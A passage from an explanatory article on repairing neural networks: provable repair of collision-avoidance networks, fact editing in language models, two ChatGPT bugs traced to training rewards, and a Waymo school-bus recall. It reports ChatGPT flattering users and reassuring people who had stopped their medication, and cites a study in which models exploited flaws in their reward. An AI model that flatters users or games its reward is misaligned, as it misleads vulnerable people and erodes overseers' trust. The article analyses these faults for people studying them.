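5. If it finds values that obey every rule, they are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for the whole region.

Reluplex took just under eight hours of computing to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks the property applied to. Another property concerned the network for drones that have just been advised "weak left" and have a large vertical separation from the other aircraft. When that aircraft is behind and to the right on a similar heading, the network should advise either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something else. Simulations had already shown that the network disagreed with the original table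 in this way, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

Even on these small networks, Reluplex ran out of time on one property for four networks and on another for the only network that property covered. It also used rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues checked that the rounding errors stayed small, but acknowledge that this does not fully guarantee the proofs.

A counterexample can also reveal a fault in the specification. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks it covered, 35 violated it. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Researchers have kept using the property to test repair methods. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of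 Neural Networks* (2023) reports repaired networks that satisfy it and agree with the originals on 99.1% to 99.8% of inputs in the first four cases listed. The property is a fair test of a repair method, but satisfying it doesn't show that the repaired networks are safer.

### From one input to a whole region

Provable repair searches for new weights that leave no bad input in a region, whereas a verifier keeps the weights fixed and searches for a bad input. When only the last layer changes, each output depends linearly on the new weights, as in the example with two weights. Each requirement is then a linear inequality, and linear programming either finds the smallest correction or proves that none exists.

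Checking a region's corners is enough to cover the infinitely many inputs inside it, because a linear score is always highest at a corner. For example, a repair might require a score of at most 1.2 whenever the first feature is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second is between 1.8 and 2.2. With the repaired weights (0.6, 0.2), the highest score among the four corners is 1.16, at (1.2, 2.2), so the whole region meets the requirement.

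A whole network's output is linear except where a unit switches on or off, which makes the output bend. Sotoudeh and Thakur divide the region along these bends and require the right output at the corners of every piece. Changing the weights of an earlier layer would normally move the bends, so they use two copies of the network. One keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, and the other uses the repaired weights to compute the output.

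They tried this on the network with the "weak left" violation. They could not divide the full five-dimensional region, so they chose ten two-dimensional slices that contained violations. Linear programming cannot express an "either/or" condition, so at each corner they used the original network's scores to choose which of the two permitted pieces of advice to require. Repairing the last layer took 21.2 seconds, and the method proved that no repair of this kind existed in any other single layer.

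In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a second copy by adding requirements on which units are on. They repaired the same network for five safety properties at once, over regions that spanned all five dimensions. The table compares the results outside the repaired regions.

| Repair | Region with a proof | Other violations corrected | Correct cases broken |
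|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, for comparison | none | 5,250 of 5,466 | 650 of 5,466 |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | ten flat slices | 5,176 of 5,466 | 0 of 5,466 |
| Tao and colleagues, local repair | 24 five-dimensional boxes | all 169,625 | 0.60% of 284 million |
| Tao and colleagues, global repair | all valid inputs for the five properties | all, by proof | not reported |

Fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the other violations than the 2021 repair, but it broke 650 correct cases. It even increased the number of errors on its own training cases from three to 181. A gentler version changed one layer and stopped early. When it changed either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 other violations and broke fewer than 1% of the correct cases, but these repairs still left 10 to 50 errors on the training cases.

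The local repair by Tao and colleagues was proven correct only inside the 24 boxes. Outside them, the repaired network violated a safety property at about 1.7 million test points where the original had satisfied all five. The global repair took 102 seconds and rules out such violations, because its 27,600 pieces cover every valid input to which the properties apply. But the properties often allow several options. The head-on property, for example, allows a turn in either direction. The global repair could have changed which option the network chose, and Tao and colleagues do not report how often it did.

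Katz and colleagues also point out that proving properties of the advice does not prove that following it avoids a collision. Proving that would require a model of how the aircraft move.

### Side effects and limits of scale

A repair can avoid side effects by changing the output only for inputs in the repaired region. Tao and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, using 100 pictures blurred by fog. A table that stored the right answers for those pictures caused no errors on other pictures, but it corrected no other foggy ones. Their own method raised accuracy on other foggy pictures by 31.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 1.3 points.

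*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) proposes attaching a small patch network to each faulty linear piece. In the foggy-digit experiment, this method, like the table of answers, had no side effects but did not generalize. The patches also made one digit network more than 2,000 times larger. Tao and Thakur (2024) report in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* that later work found the method's guarantees to be wrong, so a published proof of a repair also needs checking.

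Methods that check corners scale poorly to larger inputs, because each extra dimension doubles the number of corners. A box in the five-dimensional aircraft data has 32 corners, while a box in which all 784 pixels of a digit picture can vary has 2⁷⁸⁴. Tao and colleagues handled 16 varying pixels, which give 65,536 corners, in 3.7 hours.

Tao and Thakur's 2024 method, PREPARED, calculates upper and lower limits on the output as formulas in the new weights, so it doesn't have to list the corners. It then uses linear programming to find weights that bring those limits inside the permitted range. It repaired all 423 cases in which a network from a verification competition violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. When a network had to satisfy all its properties, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so the side effects of these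 repairs are unknown.

Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to repair a picture classifier with 17.2 million weights. They made it classify 50 foggy pictures correctly, even if the brightness of every pixel changed by up to half a level out of 255. All 50 repairs came with a proof, which covers only these tiny changes to those 50 pictures. The repaired network also correctly classified 189 of 200 pictures with other amounts of fog. But the repair lowered its accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 79.24% to 75.25%, or about 400 more errors per 10,000 pictures.

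*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes exact verifiers such as Reluplex as practical only for small and medium-sized models. Faster verifiers calculate bounds that may be too loose. Kohli and colleagues explain that such a verifier can therefore fail to prove a true property, but any property it does prove is certain to hold.

Researchers are also extending repair to other requirements. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforce limits on how strongly each part of an input influences the output, including in the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to fairness. But someone still has to write the requirement precisely, and Tao and Thakur acknowledge that this may not be possible for chatbot safety.

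### Changing one fact in a language model

Suppose a language model outputs 4 grams when doctors ask for the maximum daily dose of a drug, but a new guideline has lowered it to 3 grams. The model's makers want to correct this fact without retraining the model. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method for such edits.

ROME treats one matrix of weights in the middle of the network as a store of facts. The matrix W receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject (here the drug). It multiplies k by the weights and passes the result, the value, to later layers. An edit has four steps:

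1. Choose the layer. Meng and colleagues disrupted the model's processing of a subject with random noise, then restored its internal activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The layers that process the subject's last word, around the middle of the network, had the most effect.
2. Record the key k* that the matrix receives at the last word of the drug's name, averaged over several texts.
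3. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "3 grams".
4. Change the matrix so that it turns k* into v*.

The fourth step uses the formula

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This formula extends the correction from the two-weight example to a matrix W with many rows of weights. The error v* − Wk* is now a list of numbers, and each row receives its own multiple of the same correction, so the change to W is called rank-one. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and dividing by it reduces the correction's effect on them. If C has no effect and W is the single row (1, 1), the formula gives (−0.4, −0.8) again. If features like (2, 1) were very common in ordinary text, C would move the correction towards (0.67, −1.33), which does not change the score of (2, 1).

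Steps 1 and 4 are less closely connected than they look. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where such a test locates a fact does little to predict which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the engineers have found where the model stored the mistake.

MEMIT, a later method from the same group, changes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Its formula for one layer is

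W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between the wanted and current values. ROME enforces the new value exactly, but MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. In the two-weight example, if C is simply the identity matrix, the correction shrinks to (−0.33, −0.67). The reported input then scores 1.33 instead of 1, and the score of (2, 1) falls by 1.33 instead of 1.6.

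AlphaEdit, published in 2025, protects old facts more strictly by allowing only changes that have almost no effect on the keys of the facts it is meant to preserve. The correction (0.67, −1.33) likewise has almost no effect on (2, 1), but it disturbed (2, −1), which nobody had protected.

### Whether implied facts change

The usual tests check whether the model gives the new answer, whether it does so when someone rephrases the question, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. A doctor would also need the edited model to warn that a patient who takes one gram four times a day is over the limit.

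Two sets of test questions from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test for such consequences. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT usually repeated the new fact but often failed on questions that depended on it. On RippleEdits, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats such tests on newer models. The table gives ROME's scores after a single edit. Researchers call the "implied facts" measure portability and the "unrelated facts" measure locality.

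| Model | Implied facts, before | Implied facts, after | Unrelated facts, before | Unrelated facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.92 | 2.41 | 43.75 | 19.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.08 | 17.38 | 56.73 | 23.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.01 | 12.91 | 48.73 | 22.21 |

On the two newer models, the edits improved answers about implied facts, but these scores stayed below 20. Scores on unrelated facts fell by more than half on all three models. RECT, a variant of ROME designed to limit such damage, raised Llama 3.1's score on unrelated facts only from 23.39 to 26.55.

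Earlier results looked far better, partly because of how researchers tested the models. Yang, Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that many tests fed the model the correct answer one word-piece at a time and checked only whether it predicted the next piece. This kept an early mistake from leading to further mistakes later in the answer, as it would in real use. When the models had to write whole answers to ordinary questions, the edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with more than 95% in earlier tests.

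After an edit, a model may give the expected answer on a test even though what it has stored has not changed. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) examines whether this happens with AlphaEdit and two other recent methods.

### A thousand edits to the same model

Guidelines change often, so a medical model would need many edits. The two-weight example shows how edits can interfere with each other. After the first repair, the weights are (0.6, 0.2) and the input (2, 1) scores 1.4. Suppose someone reports that this score should be 3. The smallest correction adds (0.64, 0.32) to the weights, but it also raises the score of (1, 2) from 1 to 2.28, which undoes most of the first repair. Solving for both inputs together would have avoided this, but engineers cannot include a bug that nobody has reported yet.

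*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes the same problem in large models, where small side effects add up and later edits partly overwrite earlier ones. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) tracks the edited matrix's overall size and how unevenly it amplifies different inputs as edits accumulate. Methods like ROME add an update to the matrix with each edit, which can change both measures. The paper proposes multiplying the matrix by a kind of rotation instead, which leaves both unchanged. This keeps the matrix numerically stable, but does not alone guarantee that unrelated answers stay the same.

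Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and editing method, using the published settings. Afterward, three of the five edited models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In all three, every edit was scored as a success, and the usual locality test showed no problem. Engineers who ran only those two tests would have approved models that had lost most of their general knowledge.

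Editing can harm a model without lowering its exam score. Many language models look up documents before they answer, and have to decide whether to trust a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Anand measured how strongly a model preferred its remembered answer to the document's, using facts that had not been edited. This preference normally varies a good deal from fact to fact. After 1,000 cautious edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the variation had shrunk by 36%, although the exam score was unchanged to four decimal places. MEMIT had a similar effect and lowered the exam score slightly, from 62.75% to 60.50%. Anand concludes that the edited models had become worse at judging which documents to believe. In a medical model that consults current guidelines, this could cause more errors than the edits corrected.

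*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* also reports that every method tested got worse as edits accumulated, though some lasted longer than others.

### What a proof covers and a sample does not

The aircraft network and the language model need similar corrections to their weights, but engineers can establish much more about the aircraft network. Its inputs are five numbers with known limits, and its safety properties define the right behaviour for every input in a region. A computer can therefore prove that a repair generalises to every input in that region. It can also prove part of the repair's locality by requiring that other properties still hold.

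Nobody has written down the complete region for the dose of a drug. It would include every way of asking about the dose, every conversation in which the dose matters, and every conclusion that follows from it. Engineers can test only a sample of these, and the result depends on which questions they think of. Anand's measurements revealed damage that the standard questions had missed, and both may have missed other damage. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty, but it still gives only an estimate of how often the model is wrong on questions like those sampled.

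The pneumonia model falls between the aircraft network and the language model. Its makers had no formal specification, but each feature had its own curve, so they could see in advance which patients an edit to the asthma term would affect. A language model has no such separation, so ROME's change affects every text whose key overlaps with the edited one, and nobody can list those texts.

### Use in deployed systems

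None of these papers reports a directly repaired network in an aircraft or any other product. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers keep repairing are an early prototype, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix the "weak left" violation by retraining. Provable repair would best suit small networks with few inputs and written safety rules, as in some control systems. Users would still have to show that the rules are right and that the repaired network works in the complete system.

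The papers on editing facts also don't describe an edit to a language model that the public uses. They report tests of openly available models on prepared questions. A company could be editing its models without saying so, but the results so far give it little reason to rely on the method for medical or legal facts. Putting the current guideline into the prompt is easier to check and undo. If engineers do both, they should also test whether the edited model still relies on the guideline in the prompt as much as it should.

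## Two bugs in ChatGPT that came from its training rewards

OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of two bugs in ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with them when it should have objected. Later that year its models began to mention goblins, a harmless habit that OpenAI traced much more thoroughly than the flattery. OpenAI repaired these bugs by changing prompts, rewards and training data and by returning to an older version. It doesn't mention editing weights directly in either account.

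### How rewards shape a chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the qualities the company tries to reward. For qualities that a program cannot check, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

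In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum of the signals:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total depends on how the weight is divided:

| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
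|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Two teams could each add a ratings signal with a weight of 0.2 and find that honest answers still get a higher reward than flattering ones, even though flattering answers get the higher reward when both signals are in place.

Even a gap of 0.02 can matter, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

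π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(βR(x, y))

Here π₀ is the model before this stage and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If 20% of answers flattered the user beforehand, a gap of 0.02 raises that share to 40% when β is 50 and 65% when β is 100.

### What OpenAI's checks showed

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before releasing an update to the model.

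| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Long conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
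| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who got the new version | Users liked it |

No check before launch measured flattery. But as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack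 channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

OpenAI's managers chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update on 24 and 25 April, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call". Commenting on OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' "vibe checks".

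The A/B test was especially weak evidence because it measured whether users approved of the model, and flattery increases approval. The update had also added users' approval as a reward in training, so the test had the same flaw it needed to detect. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem, because their test patients had received the same hospital care as the patients in the training data.

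Like overall accuracy, the average rating in an A/B test can hide harm to a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, after a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if the model harmed all 70, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might give the model a thumbs-up.

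### From a suspicious prompt to a suspected reward

Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

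People first suspected the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. It was easy to suspect because outsiders had extracted its text, whereas they could not see the rewards. An OpenAI employee also said that the original prompt had had unintended effects. Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new versions, and the old one told the model to try to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase, which had looked like an obvious cause, was not to blame, and other observers said that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

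OpenAI instead blamed a combination of changes. The update included new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

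OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have directly tested whether that signal was the root cause. The signal is a likely cause, but OpenAI has not shown how much of the flattery came from it.

Experiments on other models make the explanation more plausible. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in versions where the user pushes for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several replies. As the number of replies increased, the pick agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies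 had scored higher, and less often on the others.

They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater may not share the belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

### The patch and the rollback

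Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, telling the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday it began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A new prompt takes effect quickly, but it does not remove what the model has learned. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned a small language model until it went from accepting none of the harmful requests in their test to accepting all of them. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them. OpenAI also regards system prompts as a weaker remedy than further training (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

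The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder version of the bug in service, because the earlier version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to an update from late March, which had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding, because it did not want to lose those gains by going back further. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had been too sycophantic. He and other leaders had also received warnings in March, in puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

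OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that problems with honesty, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates before release, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

### Whether later models stopped flattering people

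Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so most of these conversations probably involved other versions.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. During its training, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI reports that in early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because a model trained to do well on one sycophancy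 score will probably do well on similar ones.

Outside OpenAI, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

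Many users complained that the safer model was cold. OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement of the change, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

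OpenAI had also restored GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement for February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder notes that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", the opposite fault from flattery.

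The evidence suggests that OpenAI greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The company still has to please users to keep them, so it needs to test for flattery again each time it makes the model warmer.

### Following the goblins back to a reward

The goblin habit did little harm, but OpenAI could trace it much further because the company could count a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation:

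1. **Counting the word.** After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked the team to include them. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%.
2. **Finding the slice.** With GPT-5.4 the words became more common still. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.
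3. **Comparing rewards.** OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.
4. **Checking for spread.** Over the course of training, mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt and rose by nearly the same proportion without it.
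5. **Searching the data.** The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. They also contained raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same odd role.

The figures for the Nerdy personality imply that its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did:

(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt's instruction to be playful could explain part of this. The reward comparison showed that training was also encouraging the habit. But a third of the mentions came from other personalities, where that reward had never applied, so OpenAI also had to explain how the habit had spread.

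OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The reward made playful answers with creatures more common, and some of the model's answers then became examples for fine-tuning. This taught the model to use creature words even more, so the next round of answers could contain more of them.

Zhao and colleagues reproduced this kind of spread on a small scale. They trained two language models to mention goblins, and separately trained them in three other habits, under 15 different system prompts. Some habits appeared only under the prompt used in training, while others appeared under every prompt. Goblin mentions spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Habits generally spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was close to its state with no system prompt. The distance between these two states correlated with how confined a habit was to its training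 prompt, at 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

They suggest this happens because the model has a default personality that influences all the others, and training under a similar prompt changes the default too. Habits the model learned under a special prompt also spread more widely if they had first trained it on another task without a system prompt. They fine-tuned small models on prepared answers instead of rewarding a style, so the results support OpenAI's explanation but don't confirm it for ChatGPT.

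### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex.

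Retraining such a model to remove a verbal tic would be hard to justify, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the goblins. The command works only because the habit is still in the model's weights.

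Filtering the data can remove too much or too little. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every animal would have thrown away good examples, while a filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons. OpenAI explained how it found the probable cause, but it gave no results for a model trained entirely after these changes, so readers can't tell whether removing that cause worked.

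The method in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* might have prevented the spread. It penalizes changes to a reference personality during training. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, between 42% and 55% of a model's answers exploited flaws in the reward. The penalty cut this to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

### Why flattery is harder to trace

Searching for particular words can't reliably identify flattery, because a phrase like "Great idea" is flattery only if the idea is bad. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became sycophantic after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that looked neutral. The researchers used an automatic method to look for the responsible examples, but removing as many as 60,000 of the examples it picked had little effect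 on sycophancy, though the method worked well for other behaviours. Six other ways of training on such pairs produced at least as much sycophancy as the original one.

Researchers test tracing methods on planted faults, as they do with other debugging tools. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) plants harmful training examples and checks whether a method ranks them highest.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT", by giving extra reward early in training to some answers that contained "QZXBT". Nautiyal then tested several methods of finding those answers by comparing gradients, the changes that each training step makes to the weights. The methods did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by the size of the change alone, without looking at the behaviour, did as well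 or better in two of three training runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned a lot. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual answers, the results changed from run to run.

Removing the rewarded answers and retraining gave a much clearer result. In a closely matched experiment, this reduced how often the model produced the planted word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers made no difference. The test is practical for a small model, but before trying it on a large one, a company would need a short list of suspects, like the one that counting words produced for the goblins.

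### When testers' impressions and metrics disagree

In both cases a person noticed the problem before any automatic test did. The researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins proposed two words to count, and the check took almost no effort. But the 175% rise did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.5 had started training. The testers of the April update had a harder task, because they had to persuade managers to hold back a model that users liked and had no measurement to counter the A/B test.

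OpenAI's account covers one launch in which the testers were right and does not count the times a good model felt wrong to them, so it does not establish that OpenAI should have listened. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, or 17%, would be correct. Blocking every update they disliked would delay 19 sound ones to stop 4 bad ones, which would still be worthwhile if a bad launch did more than about five times as much harm as a needless delay. Flattery that reaches people in a mental health crisis probably does that much harm, but the goblin bug does not.

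The real rates are unknown, and the five major updates that OpenAI made to GPT-4o in the year after its launch are too few to estimate them. Users would also go without sound updates while managers investigated false alarms, and those updates might have corrected medical errors or improved the model's response to people in distress.

Managers can reduce that downside by ordering a specific test after a warning, before they decide whether to block the launch. If the testers of the April update had already named sycophancy, as the employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, and compared how often each agreed. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A tester who can say only that a model feels off gives the engineers much less to measure. In such cases,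 OpenAI's trial with volunteers might help if OpenAI asks them what went wrong as well as whether they liked the model.

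## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. In 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found that a similar combination had caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses. Unlike flattery, this breaks a precise rule. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and state laws require other drivers to stop and wait until the signals end.

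Waymo had to explain the fault publicly because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes manufacturers' recall reports and some of its own correspondence about investigations.

### A feature that worked until the software changed

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The driving software already had features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car forward to clear the way, even though the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

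On this account, the cars had detected the buses, since they had already begun to yield to them. The fault came from how two parts of the software interacted. Suppose the software moves a waiting car whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. For a bus that is loading children, the old prediction method estimates a 20% chance and the new one 60%. The table shows what the car does with each combination.

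| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feature for clearing the way | waits | waits |
| With the feature for clearing the way | waits | drives on |

Engineers could miss this fault if they tested the new method's average accuracy, and they would not see it if they tested the feature with the old predictions. To find it before release, they would have had to test the complete new software in enough encounters with stopped school buses.

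The bug was a regression, since the cars had handled these situations correctly before the release. It also shows that past driving can reveal little about new software. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the release. None of those miles tested the new software. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier miles had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

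Removing either the feature or the new prediction method would have prevented the bug. Waymo instead changed the software's priorities so that it no longer puts clearing the way above waiting for a school bus with active signals. This blocks the harmful effect, but the software may still wrongly calculate that the car is in the way. Rolling back to the software from before August would also have removed the interaction, but it would have undone later improvements, as rollbacks usually do. The update with this fix also made other changes to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Waymo did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one change helped.

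### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of Waymo's driverless cars receive the August release |
| 22 September | First known event that Waymo later attributed to the bug |
| October | Engineers study a rise in illegal passes, find the cause and write a correction |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule |
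| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

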